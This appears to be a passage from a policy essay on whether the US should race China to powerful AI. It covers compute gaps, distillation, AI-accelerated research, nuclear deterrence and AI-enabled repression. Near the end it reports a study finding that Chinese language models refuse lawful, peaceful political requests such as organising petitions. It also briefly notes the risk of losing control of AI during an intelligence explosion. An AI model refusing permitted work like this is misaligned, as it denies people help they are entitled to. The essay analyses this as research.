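The requirement must halve about 3.3 times to fall tenfold (the base-2 logarithm of 10 is about 3.3), which takes about 27 months. Astral Codex Ten instead equates a tenfold gap with one to two years, based largely on private conversations. That implies a halving time of about 4 to 7 months. The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the delay a given compute gap causes, so the table shows both ends of the range.

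| Comparison | US advantage | Months, if the requirement halves every 8 months | Months, if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | about 7-fold | 23 | 11 |
| Projection if controls tighten (Anthropic) | 11-fold | 28 | 14 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 25-fold | 37 | 19 |
| Compute produced in 2026, with unrestricted H200 sales (IFP) | 1.2- to 6.7-fold | 2 to 22 | 1 to 11 |

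Nearly all these figures exceed the observed gap of three to ten months, partly because the formula assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. If that compute doubles every year, a tenfold gap takes about 16 months to close rather than 27.

The formula also treats each country as a single developer, but American compute is divided among several competing companies, and much of it is used to serve customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, on the uncertain assumption that the country uses a fifth of its capacity on average. xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly 660,000 at the end of 2025, so China may have several times as much compute as one American competitor had then. If the Chinese government were willing to take chips from its companies and pool them, it could narrow the gap faster than the national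 totals suggest, but it would have to get a mixture of old, new, foreign and Chinese chips to work together.

### How Chinese companies stay close

The rest of the difference has to do with what Chinese companies get from abroad. One source is distillation, in which a model is trained on a rival's outputs and can pick up what the rival's developers spent large sums to discover. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is the injured party and wants laws against the practice, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned it. The number of exchanges does not measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from them. Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, since a model trained mainly to imitate another has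 little to learn from it once the two are equally capable.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had also brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total, and at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Astral Codex Ten, citing IFP's projections, writes that smuggling at its usual rate would cut the American advantage in new compute for 2026 from 31-fold to 10-fold. With an 8-month halving time, that reduction is equivalent to about 13 months.

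Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. This is lawful because US export law covers chip sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have reasons to leave it open. Renting lets American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps business with American suppliers, and keeps a threat in reserve. A customer who rents chips, unlike one who owns them, can also lose access overnight.

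Methods spread legally between democracies and autocracies through published research and open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances on one side soon reach the other, through diffusion or theft.

Stealing a model's weights would help an autocracy more than any of this, because it would have the finished model at once. A theft just before a decisive moment could erase a lead that took the United States years to build. The thief would still need chips to run the model. Amodei describes powerful AI as millions of copies working together, and a country with a seventh of the compute could run far fewer of them. It would also have less computing time to develop the next model.

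Most of these channels therefore help China keep up but not take the lead. To lead, it would need enough compute of its own, or a much better way of using what it has, and it would have to make discoveries before others did. The small measured gap shows that China is good at following, but it is weaker evidence of whether China could overtake.

### Whether China is trying to be first

Anthropic says the CCP is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, citing the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Chinese companies also want more compute. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to the think tank Brookings, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than two million H200s.

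The Chinese government's programmes, by contrast, emphasise using AI across the economy and public services. Brookings describes both the 2017 national AI plan and the newer AI+ initiative as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. Astral Codex Ten calls the approach "fast follow" and says China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it builds up its chip industry, and hopes to win by putting good-enough AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than the Americans do. A government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would be unlikely to accept that delay. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

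Much of this evidence is ambiguous, because a country that can't get enough chips and one that doesn't badly want them will both tend to spend less and make the most of smaller models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other data that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will have 141,000 in early 2028. By comparison, McGuire puts xAI's Colossus in Memphis at about 275,000 H200s in late 2025. China's modest plans could be the result of caution or of the memory shortage.

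Beijing's handling of the chips it is allowed to buy is better evidence, because it can choose whether to accept them. It refused to let Chinese companies import Nvidia's H20, a weaker relative of the H200, when Washington was willing to allow the sale. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. It may also have been meant to protect demand for Huawei's chips. Either way, Beijing was willing to give up computing power now for an advantage later, and a government that believed the contest would end within two or three years would be unlikely to do that. The companies' reported H200 orders show that they are in more of a hurry.

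Astral Codex Ten names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as a notable Chinese believer in superintelligence. China's leadership could come to share his view in less time than it takes to build a chip factory, and could then buy every chip on offer and pool those already in the country. Its present behaviour is therefore decent evidence of what it will do in the next year or two, but weaker evidence of what it will do when powerful AI arrives.

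### How far policy changes the odds

McGuire, IFP and Anthropic give their estimates in compute or months, but the argument needs an estimate of how much a policy lowers the chance that an autocracy is first (q in the formula for lock-in risk). A simple model shows how a lead in months might translate into that chance. In the model, policy sets the lead the United States can expect, and unforeseen events then lengthen or shorten it. China is first if those events more than wipe out the lead. The table assumes that China is trying its best and that the effect of the events follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the size of a typical surprise.

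| Typical surprise | Chance that China is first with an expected US lead of 1 month | With 4 months | With 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 9% | under 1% |
| 6 months | 43% | 25% | under 1% |
| 12 months | 47% | 37% | 7% |

The 4-month column is close to today's measured gap. The 18-month column is the middle of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The 1-month column is a pessimistic guess about the gap if Nvidia could sell freely.

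In this illustration, extending the lead from 4 months to 18 lowers China's chance of reaching powerful AI first by 9 to 30 percentage points. Anthropic's target may be too optimistic, since it requires closing several channels that have stayed open for years. If tighter controls only doubled the lead to 8 months, the reduction in the middle row would be 16 points instead of 25. Refusing to loosen the controls keeps the lead at 4 months rather than 1, which lowers China's chance by 10 to 28 points, with the largest effect when surprises are small.

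Past surprises have been small. Raschka lists lags of about two to six months at launch for major open-weight releases since 2024, including American ones. But a theft of model weights, a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan or a sudden speed-up in AI research could each change the lead by more than anything in that record.

All these numbers should be lower if China may not be trying to be first. If there is an even chance that it makes a serious attempt, and almost no chance that it gets there first otherwise, tightening the controls would reduce its chance of being first by about 5 to 15 percentage points. The q of 0.2 in the moderate illustration is then somewhat high but not absurd. The alarmed illustration used 0.4, which requires China to have at least a 40 percent chance of winning without the policy. Unless the alternative to the policy is selling China the chips, that is hard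 to believe, because China is behind in models, has about a seventh of the compute and may not be racing.

These figures are for policies that slow the follower. For a crash programme to speed up American AI, q could be close to zero, because the programme would speed up Chinese companies too as long as they can copy what American companies do within months.

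## Does being first give a decisive advantage?

AI is already speeding up AI research, at least at some American companies. But nobody has shown that a lead of months, or even of a year or two, would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. The second premise needs both, because a decisive strategic advantage comes at the end of a long chain:

1. The leader's AI does much of the work of AI research, so its progress speeds up.
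2. Its lead grows faster than rivals can copy it.
3. The better AI speeds up science and industry as well as software.
4. The leader turns the new science into large numbers of better weapons before its rivals do.
5. With those weapons it can disarm a nuclear power, or make a believable threat to.
6. It can turn military success into lasting control.

The leader must also keep control of its own AI throughout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this would be harder in an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one.

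### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence, much of it secret, is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

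According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the main measure, an index that combines many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

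Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and it gains if investors believe its models are improving quickly. METR took no payment for the work.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. AI mainly helps with the algorithms, so to double overall progress, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. That in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter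 equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to grow four to nine times, the square of two to three. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If she is right, AI already contributes a great deal, but a shortage of compute for experiments keeps most of that contribution from speeding up progress.

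Whether this becomes an explosion depends on whether the process can keep accelerating without ever more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks better AI supplies much more labour than he had believed, but that experiments could still limit how much this labour adds to total effort. He also thinks some algorithms may only emerge when developers train at a larger scale. He expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

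Others are more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that by some point in 2027 AI will probably be good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

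AI does worse when it has to decide what is worth trying. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

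OpenAI's own reports on automating research are mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area.

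The first step of the chain already holds in a weak form, because AI speeds up research led by people. The strong version of the argument requires AI that can lead the research itself. Such AI could come soon, but the public evidence for this is mostly extrapolation.

### What a lead in months is worth

METR's best-known measure gives a rough idea of how far apart two countries' models would be. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers. If both countries improve at that rate:

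ratio of horizons = 2^(lead in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lead | Leader's horizon compared with the follower's | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times as long | 15 hours |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 times | 16 minutes |

The first two rows roughly match the present gaps on general tests and in cybersecurity. The last two are the ends of the range Anthropic hopes for. In this calculation, a 3-month lead makes a modest difference. With a 24-month lead, the leader's agent can take on several days' work, while the follower's can help with a small chore.

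The ratio depends heavily on the pace of progress. A 12-month lead would mean a hundredfold difference, rather than a tenfold one, if horizons doubled every 1.8 months, but only about a threefold difference if they doubled every 7.2 months.

None of this measures military power. A model with ten times the horizon isn't ten times as intelligent, and it doesn't make its owner's army ten times as strong. Most of the tasks are software problems whose answers a program can check, while a general has to make judgements against an enemy who is trying to mislead him. A horizon also counts a task as within reach when the model succeeds half the time, which is good enough for a programmer who can try again but not for a surprise attack on a nuclear arsenal. And it doesn't depend on how many copies of the model a country can run, so it leaves out America's sevenfold advantage in compute.

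Even for research work, horizons measured on tests may be far too long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares them with the companies' internal data. Naam extrapolates from public tests to a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times what OpenAI found on its own researchers' work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for that work. Some of those tasks may have been impossible for any model, an objection that Naam discusses. But OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours also suggests a horizon of a few hours rather than 27.

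The table also doesn't account for thresholds. A tenfold difference in horizon matters little if both sides' AI can already do everything needed to build a weapon, but a small difference matters a great deal if only the leader's AI can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing assume there is a level at which AI dominates everything below it, including AI one step behind. They find it more plausible that dominance takes a wide gap. For example, level 30 might defeat level 15 but not level 29.

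### Do leads grow or leak away?

Proponents often say that a small lead will grow once AI improves itself. This could mean that the follower falls further behind in time, or that the gap in ability widens. Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader did, exactly four months later. The lead stays at four months even when the leader's research speeds up, because the follower's research speeds up in the same way four months afterwards. The gap in ability still widens, because the leader now makes more progress in four months than it did before.

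Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a bit more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the pace, a lead of one to three years equals 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which roughly matches the 20 to 30 years he gives for the technology gap in the Gulf War. But a four-month lead equals little more than three years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight with equipment much older than their enemy's. For a four-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal.

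A lead measured in months can also grow if the follower can't repeat what the leader did, most likely because it lacks the compute. In Cotra's formula, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute for experiments but the same research labour finds better algorithms at about 38 percent of the leader's pace. If AI does the research, that labour runs on chips too, and the follower's pace could fall to a seventh of the leader's. This is the best argument for a runaway lead, but it holds only while the follower has to find the algorithms for itself.

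Being first usually need not give a decisive advantage. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader who moves faster can also speed up its rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had benefited in the same way when Google published the design that today's language models are based on.

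Some technical leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. AI models are much easier to copy than the chips that run them. The American advantage is therefore more likely to last in hardware than in any particular model or discovery.

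Secrecy could slow the leaks. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model that its developer never releases, and a company whose AI does most of its research has fewer employees who could leave with its secrets. Anthropic's redactions show that it thinks its methods are worth hiding. But secrecy offers little protection against theft by a state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two to three on a common five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage concludes that other states will by default stay close behind the United States.

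Theft matters less during an extremely fast intelligence explosion, because a model stolen in March might be badly out of date by June. If the leader pauses to test its systems or build weapons, theft matters more, because the thief can use that time to catch up.

### From better AI to a stronger military

Even a lasting lead in AI must have effects beyond computers to be decisive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents are experts in AI, not in factories or drug trials, and ideas have to go through experiments, procurement and production before they have practical effects. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do nearly all valuable computer work better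 and more cheaply than people, but he takes no position on robots.

Turning an AI lead into military power is slow for the same reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that countries can quickly turn AI into military dominance. They think military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A better drone design, for example, adds little military strength until the drones are mass-produced.

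How long the leader has the new weapons to itself depends on how quickly each side can build them:

time with the weapon alone = lead in AI + follower's building time − leader's building time

Suppose the leader is six months ahead in AI and needs three years to design, build and deploy a weapon. If the follower needs only two and a half years, because it has more factories or fewer procurement rules, both sides deploy the weapon at the same time despite the leader's head start. China could well be the faster builder because of its large manufacturing industry, so a Chinese lead in AI might produce weapons sooner than an American one. A leader could shorten its building time with AI-run robot factories, but it would have to build those first.

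Cyber weapons are the exception because software needs no factory and can be built in almost no time, so a lead of months in AI could become a lead of months in hacking. Yet a country that is behind can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is weaker at cybersecurity than the best closed models, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

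### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the second premise. If a country can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, it has a *second-strike* force, and better tanks, drones or hackers are not enough to conquer it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit second-strike forces with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and ask whether AGI will end this deterrence. The country leading in AI would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent anyone from giving the order to launch.

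*Finding the weapons.* Missile submarines survive because they are quiet and the ocean is large. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as underwater microphones, satellites and drones. But it can only use signals that reach a sensor, so the leader would also have to build and maintain a vast network of sensors across the oceans. The other side would notice this network and could attack it. The leader would also have to find every submarine at about the same time, because any it missed could strike back. One American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

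Mobile launchers on land are easier to see than submarines, but they move, and they can hide in tunnels or among decoys. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a truck can drive 20 kilometres in that time, so the attacker needs to track the launchers continuously. AI would help more here than at sea, because satellites already produce more images than people can look at.

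Some arithmetic shows how well all this has to work. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is the same and independent of the others:

chance that none survives = (chance of destroying each launcher)^100

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
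| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroys 95 percent of the launchers has won an astonishing military victory and still faces five missiles.

*Stopping them in flight.* If those five missiles carry three warheads each, and missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance of stopping all 15 is about 21 percent. At 99 percent per warhead, it is 86 percent. No country's defences are close to that against a large nuclear power. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but decoys are cheap in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon, and the country launching the missiles can also add more warheads. The leader would again need time, in this case to manufacture interceptors.

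*Attacking the command system.* The calculations above assume that an attacker must deal with each launcher separately. An attack on communications could stop them all at once by blocking the order to fire, and it would rely on hacking, where AI is already strong. Rendall and colleagues count such attacks among the new dangers of military AI. Arbel and Tokson reply that many Chinese, American and Russian nuclear systems are not on any network and are hard to disrupt by cyberattack.

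Governments can also arrange for retaliation without an order. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", for the same purpose. Such arrangements protect deterrence but increase the danger of accidental war.

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. As Rendall and colleagues describe his argument, countries can defend their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The argument is strong because the attacker must succeed almost perfectly the first time, with no full rehearsal, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. Many countermeasures are also old and simple, so a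 country that is years behind in AI can still dig tunnels, build decoys, keep more submarines at sea and add warheads.

Critics can answer Fearon in at least three ways. The first is that superintelligence might find something no human has thought of. Rendall and colleagues mention a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's complaint that nobody can usefully define a mind we can't conceive of, pointing out that viruses killed people before modern medicine, when they were hard to conceive of. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it is no reason to think a disarming weapon is likely. It also applies much better to an AI vastly beyond human ability than to systems separated by a lead of a few months.

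A better reply is that countermeasures work only if the defender builds them before the attack, and it may not know which ones it needs. If the leader secretly developed a new way of detecting submarines, the defender might learn of it only after its submarines had been destroyed. This reply is weaker if the leader needs a new sensor network or a fleet of interceptors, because these take time to build and the defender might notice. A new way of analysing data from existing sensors would be easier to hide.

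The remaining reply is that the leading country may not need to disarm its rivals. It could get its way through threats, economic pressure or subversion, without ever doing enough to provoke a nuclear response. No government wants to start a nuclear war over a trade rule or a hacked ministry. But even if the leading country won many small disputes this way, its rivals could still refuse the demands that matter most to them, so it would have great influence but not complete domination.

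The leader also has to *believe* that it can disarm its rival. Even if an AI estimated a 99 percent chance of success, a cautious government would hesitate to risk its cities on that estimate, though a reckless one might not. The rival can't count an AI's abilities as it can count missiles, so it may fear a disarming attack that the leader couldn't carry out.

Proponents rarely mention that world domination would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to neutralise the American arsenal, which includes quiet submarines at sea at all times, and deal with Russia, Britain, France and India as well. The United States would face a smaller Chinese arsenal that depends more on land-based missiles. An American lead is therefore more likely to threaten China's deterrent than a Chinese lead is to threaten America's. This weakens the argument that the United States should fear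 losing the race, and it gives Beijing more reason to fear an American victory.

### When military superiority is not enough

A country can win every battle and still fail to get what it wanted. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. In each, the United States was far stronger than its opponents by every measure, tried to change a regime or ensure its preferred side won, and in his judgement failed. Because China is vastly more powerful than any of those opponents, he concludes that being "merely much more powerful" than China would not be enough.

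His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently driven off visitors. It shows that even an enormous technological advantage doesn't guarantee control by morally acceptable means. But India could easily take the island and has good reasons to leave it alone. Mateusz admits that other factors are involved, and the example proves little about a government determined to conquer.

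The three wars are better evidence, though Germany and Japan are counterexamples. The Allies occupied both countries after 1945 and made lasting changes to their politics. Both had suffered total defeat in wars that the victors cared about enough to fight to the end. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, American voters and soldiers eventually lost the will to continue.

An autocracy with powerful AI might not have that weakness. It might care less about civilian deaths, and it could use automated surveillance and armed machines instead of sending young people to patrol villages, as the United States had to. Mateusz defines success partly as victory at an acceptable moral cost, a standard that is much harder for a democracy to meet than for a ruthless dictator. Advantages that aren't decisive for the United States might therefore be decisive for its rival, at least against countries without nuclear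 weapons.

This calls for a small change to the formula for lock-in risk, which used the same d, the chance that winning is decisive, for both kinds of winner. With dA for an autocracy and dD for a democracy, it becomes:

reduction in lock-in risk = q × s × (dA × uA − dD × uD)

In the moderate illustration, lowering d from 0.3 to 0.2 for the democracy alone raises the reduction from 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The difference is small because that illustration already assumes that a democracy would probably not abuse a victory.

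The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts often compare the arrival of superintelligence with that of the atomic bomb, but questions how well the comparison fits. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb, which was something like a decisive weapon. Yet it could not, or would not, use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end the monopoly. However, the United States had few bombs at first, and a superintelligent adviser might have found more effective ways to use a four-year lead.

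### If the advantage is large but not decisive

The second premise could fail at several points, and nuclear deterrence looks like the hardest obstacle. The premise can be reduced to three conditions: research speeds up enough to turn months into decades, the lead lasts long enough to produce weapons, and the weapons defeat nuclear deterrence. To reach the d of 0.3 in the moderate illustration, each condition needs a chance of about two-thirds, given the ones before it. The alarmed illustration used 0.8, which needs about 93 percent for each. Given METR's findings, two-thirds is a reasonable guess for the first condition. It seems much too high for the third, unless the AI is far beyond anything that a lead of a few months would produce. If the second and third have chances of 40 and 25 percent, d is about 0.07. These are guesses, but anyone who prefers 0.3 has to explain how the leader would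 overcome nuclear-armed submarines.

A large advantage that falls short of a decisive one would still help a country protect its power stations and banks from hackers, bargain harder and sell more AI. An autocracy with such an advantage could also put heavy pressure on neighbours that have no nuclear weapons and no reliable protector. The lack of a decisive advantage does not weaken the part of the argument about repression at home.

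But the argument about domination is weaker here, because a country that comes second can try again, so its loss need not be permanent. Anthropic itself supports this point when it objects to the word "race" on the grounds that the competition has no finish line. If nobody can win for good, a country has to keep taking risks to stay ahead. Suppose staying ahead adds a one percent chance of catastrophe each year. After ten years the total is nearly 10 percent, and the country must still defend its lead in the eleventh. A government might accept a danger of that size once to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but it would need a much stronger reason than better trade terms and a safer power grid to go on accepting it.

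## Would AI make repression at home permanent?

AI already helps the Chinese government control its population, and stronger AI would probably help it more. Whether any regime could use AI to stay in power forever is much less certain, because its own insiders, foreign powers or the AI itself could still bring it down. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to repress its own citizens, so this danger depends less than the others on which country leads in AI.

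### What AI would change for a dictator

Dictators have always needed other people to watch, arrest and shoot for them. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 East Germans. They knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime could no longer count on its own men or on Soviet troops to suppress it. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces didn't shoot, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

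Powerful AI could take over both surveillance and the use of force. Amodei thinks it could probably break into any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Armed drones could then follow those people. Surveillance needs only software and sensors, but replacing soldiers and police also takes huge numbers of reliable drones or robots. A regime might therefore automate surveillance years before it automated force, and until it had done both, its soldiers could still refuse to use it.

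AI might also help rulers find out what people think. Citizens hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent, and officials hold back bad news. According to earlier research summarised in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), this gives autocrats reason to tolerate some criticism, which exposes corrupt officials and failing policies, and to concentrate on stopping people from organising. AI that read private conversations could supply the same information without rulers having to allow public criticism. But officials who falsify statistics also corrupt the data the AI works from, and people who know they are being monitored may become careful in private too.

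Many dictatorships have changed course after the dictator died. Deng Xiaoping reversed much of what Mao had done, and Juan Carlos, the successor Franco had groomed for years, helped turn Spain into a democracy. An AI trained to apply the ruler's views could keep enforcing them after his death.

Economic failure, which helped to destroy the Soviet Union, might also become less of a threat to autocrats. They now need skilled workers and business owners, who can strike, emigrate or hide their money. If machines did most of the work, a government could get its income from the machines and ignore strikes.

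### What Chinese police gained from facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurements of AI's effect on unrest. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

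It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from its weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where police already owned more AI. Their main estimate is approximately:

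effect of protest-friendly weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose by a quarter less in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI than average. A similar increase in both AI and surveillance cameras cut the rise by at least half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI that hospitals, schools and other agencies bought had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run local government. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

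The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly uncertain. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the four versions the researchers report. The formula also fits a straight line to ordinary local unrest, so it is a poor guide to an uprising against the party, even though, taken literally, it implies that weather would stop affecting unrest once a prefecture had four standard deviations more AI than average. Beraja and colleagues write that they don't consider AI the main source of China's political stability. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite all this equipment, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

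The study is also evidence against the hope that repression will ruin the economy that funds it. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, many of them for commercial customers. Facial recognition may be a special case, since police can give companies enormous numbers of pictures to train on. A company developing medicines would gain much less from a police contract.

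### Language models as censors and detectives

Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, and language models can judge what a person means, which used to take a human reader. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) find that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, which by law must censor their own services. More than 100 job advertisements for censors indicate that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, but the researchers expect this need to shrink as AI improves. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study.

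Ryan and colleagues also describe AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and write that Beijing is pushing courts to let AI recommend verdicts and sentences. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for small languages, so the state is backing models that can monitor speech and writing in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. For *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), the Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents and found local police replacing ageing equipment with AI meant to track people and predict unrest. The documents are good evidence of what the police want, but they don't show whether the AI can predict unrest accurately.

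Governments may also be tempted to ban more if AI makes bans easier to enforce. A Chinese law on ethnic unity, in force since the summer of 2026, forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. To enforce it fully, the state would need to listen inside people's homes. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce such a broad law, though they infer this from the law's wording.

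Liu and colleagues tested which political tasks ten language models refuse to help with. In their main experiment, every request was lawful and peaceful, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition, and they varied the place by changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. Earlier research found that Chinese internet censorship has the same priority. The reason is presumably that people who have learned to organise in support of a government can also organise against it.

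But the models were less selective than the censors and refused some criticism that wouldn't have helped anyone organise. A government that left censorship to such models could lose the complaints it relies on to find its own failures. The researchers can't tell whether Chinese regulation caused the refusals. In a separate comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful ones. With only eight models, though, chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.24).

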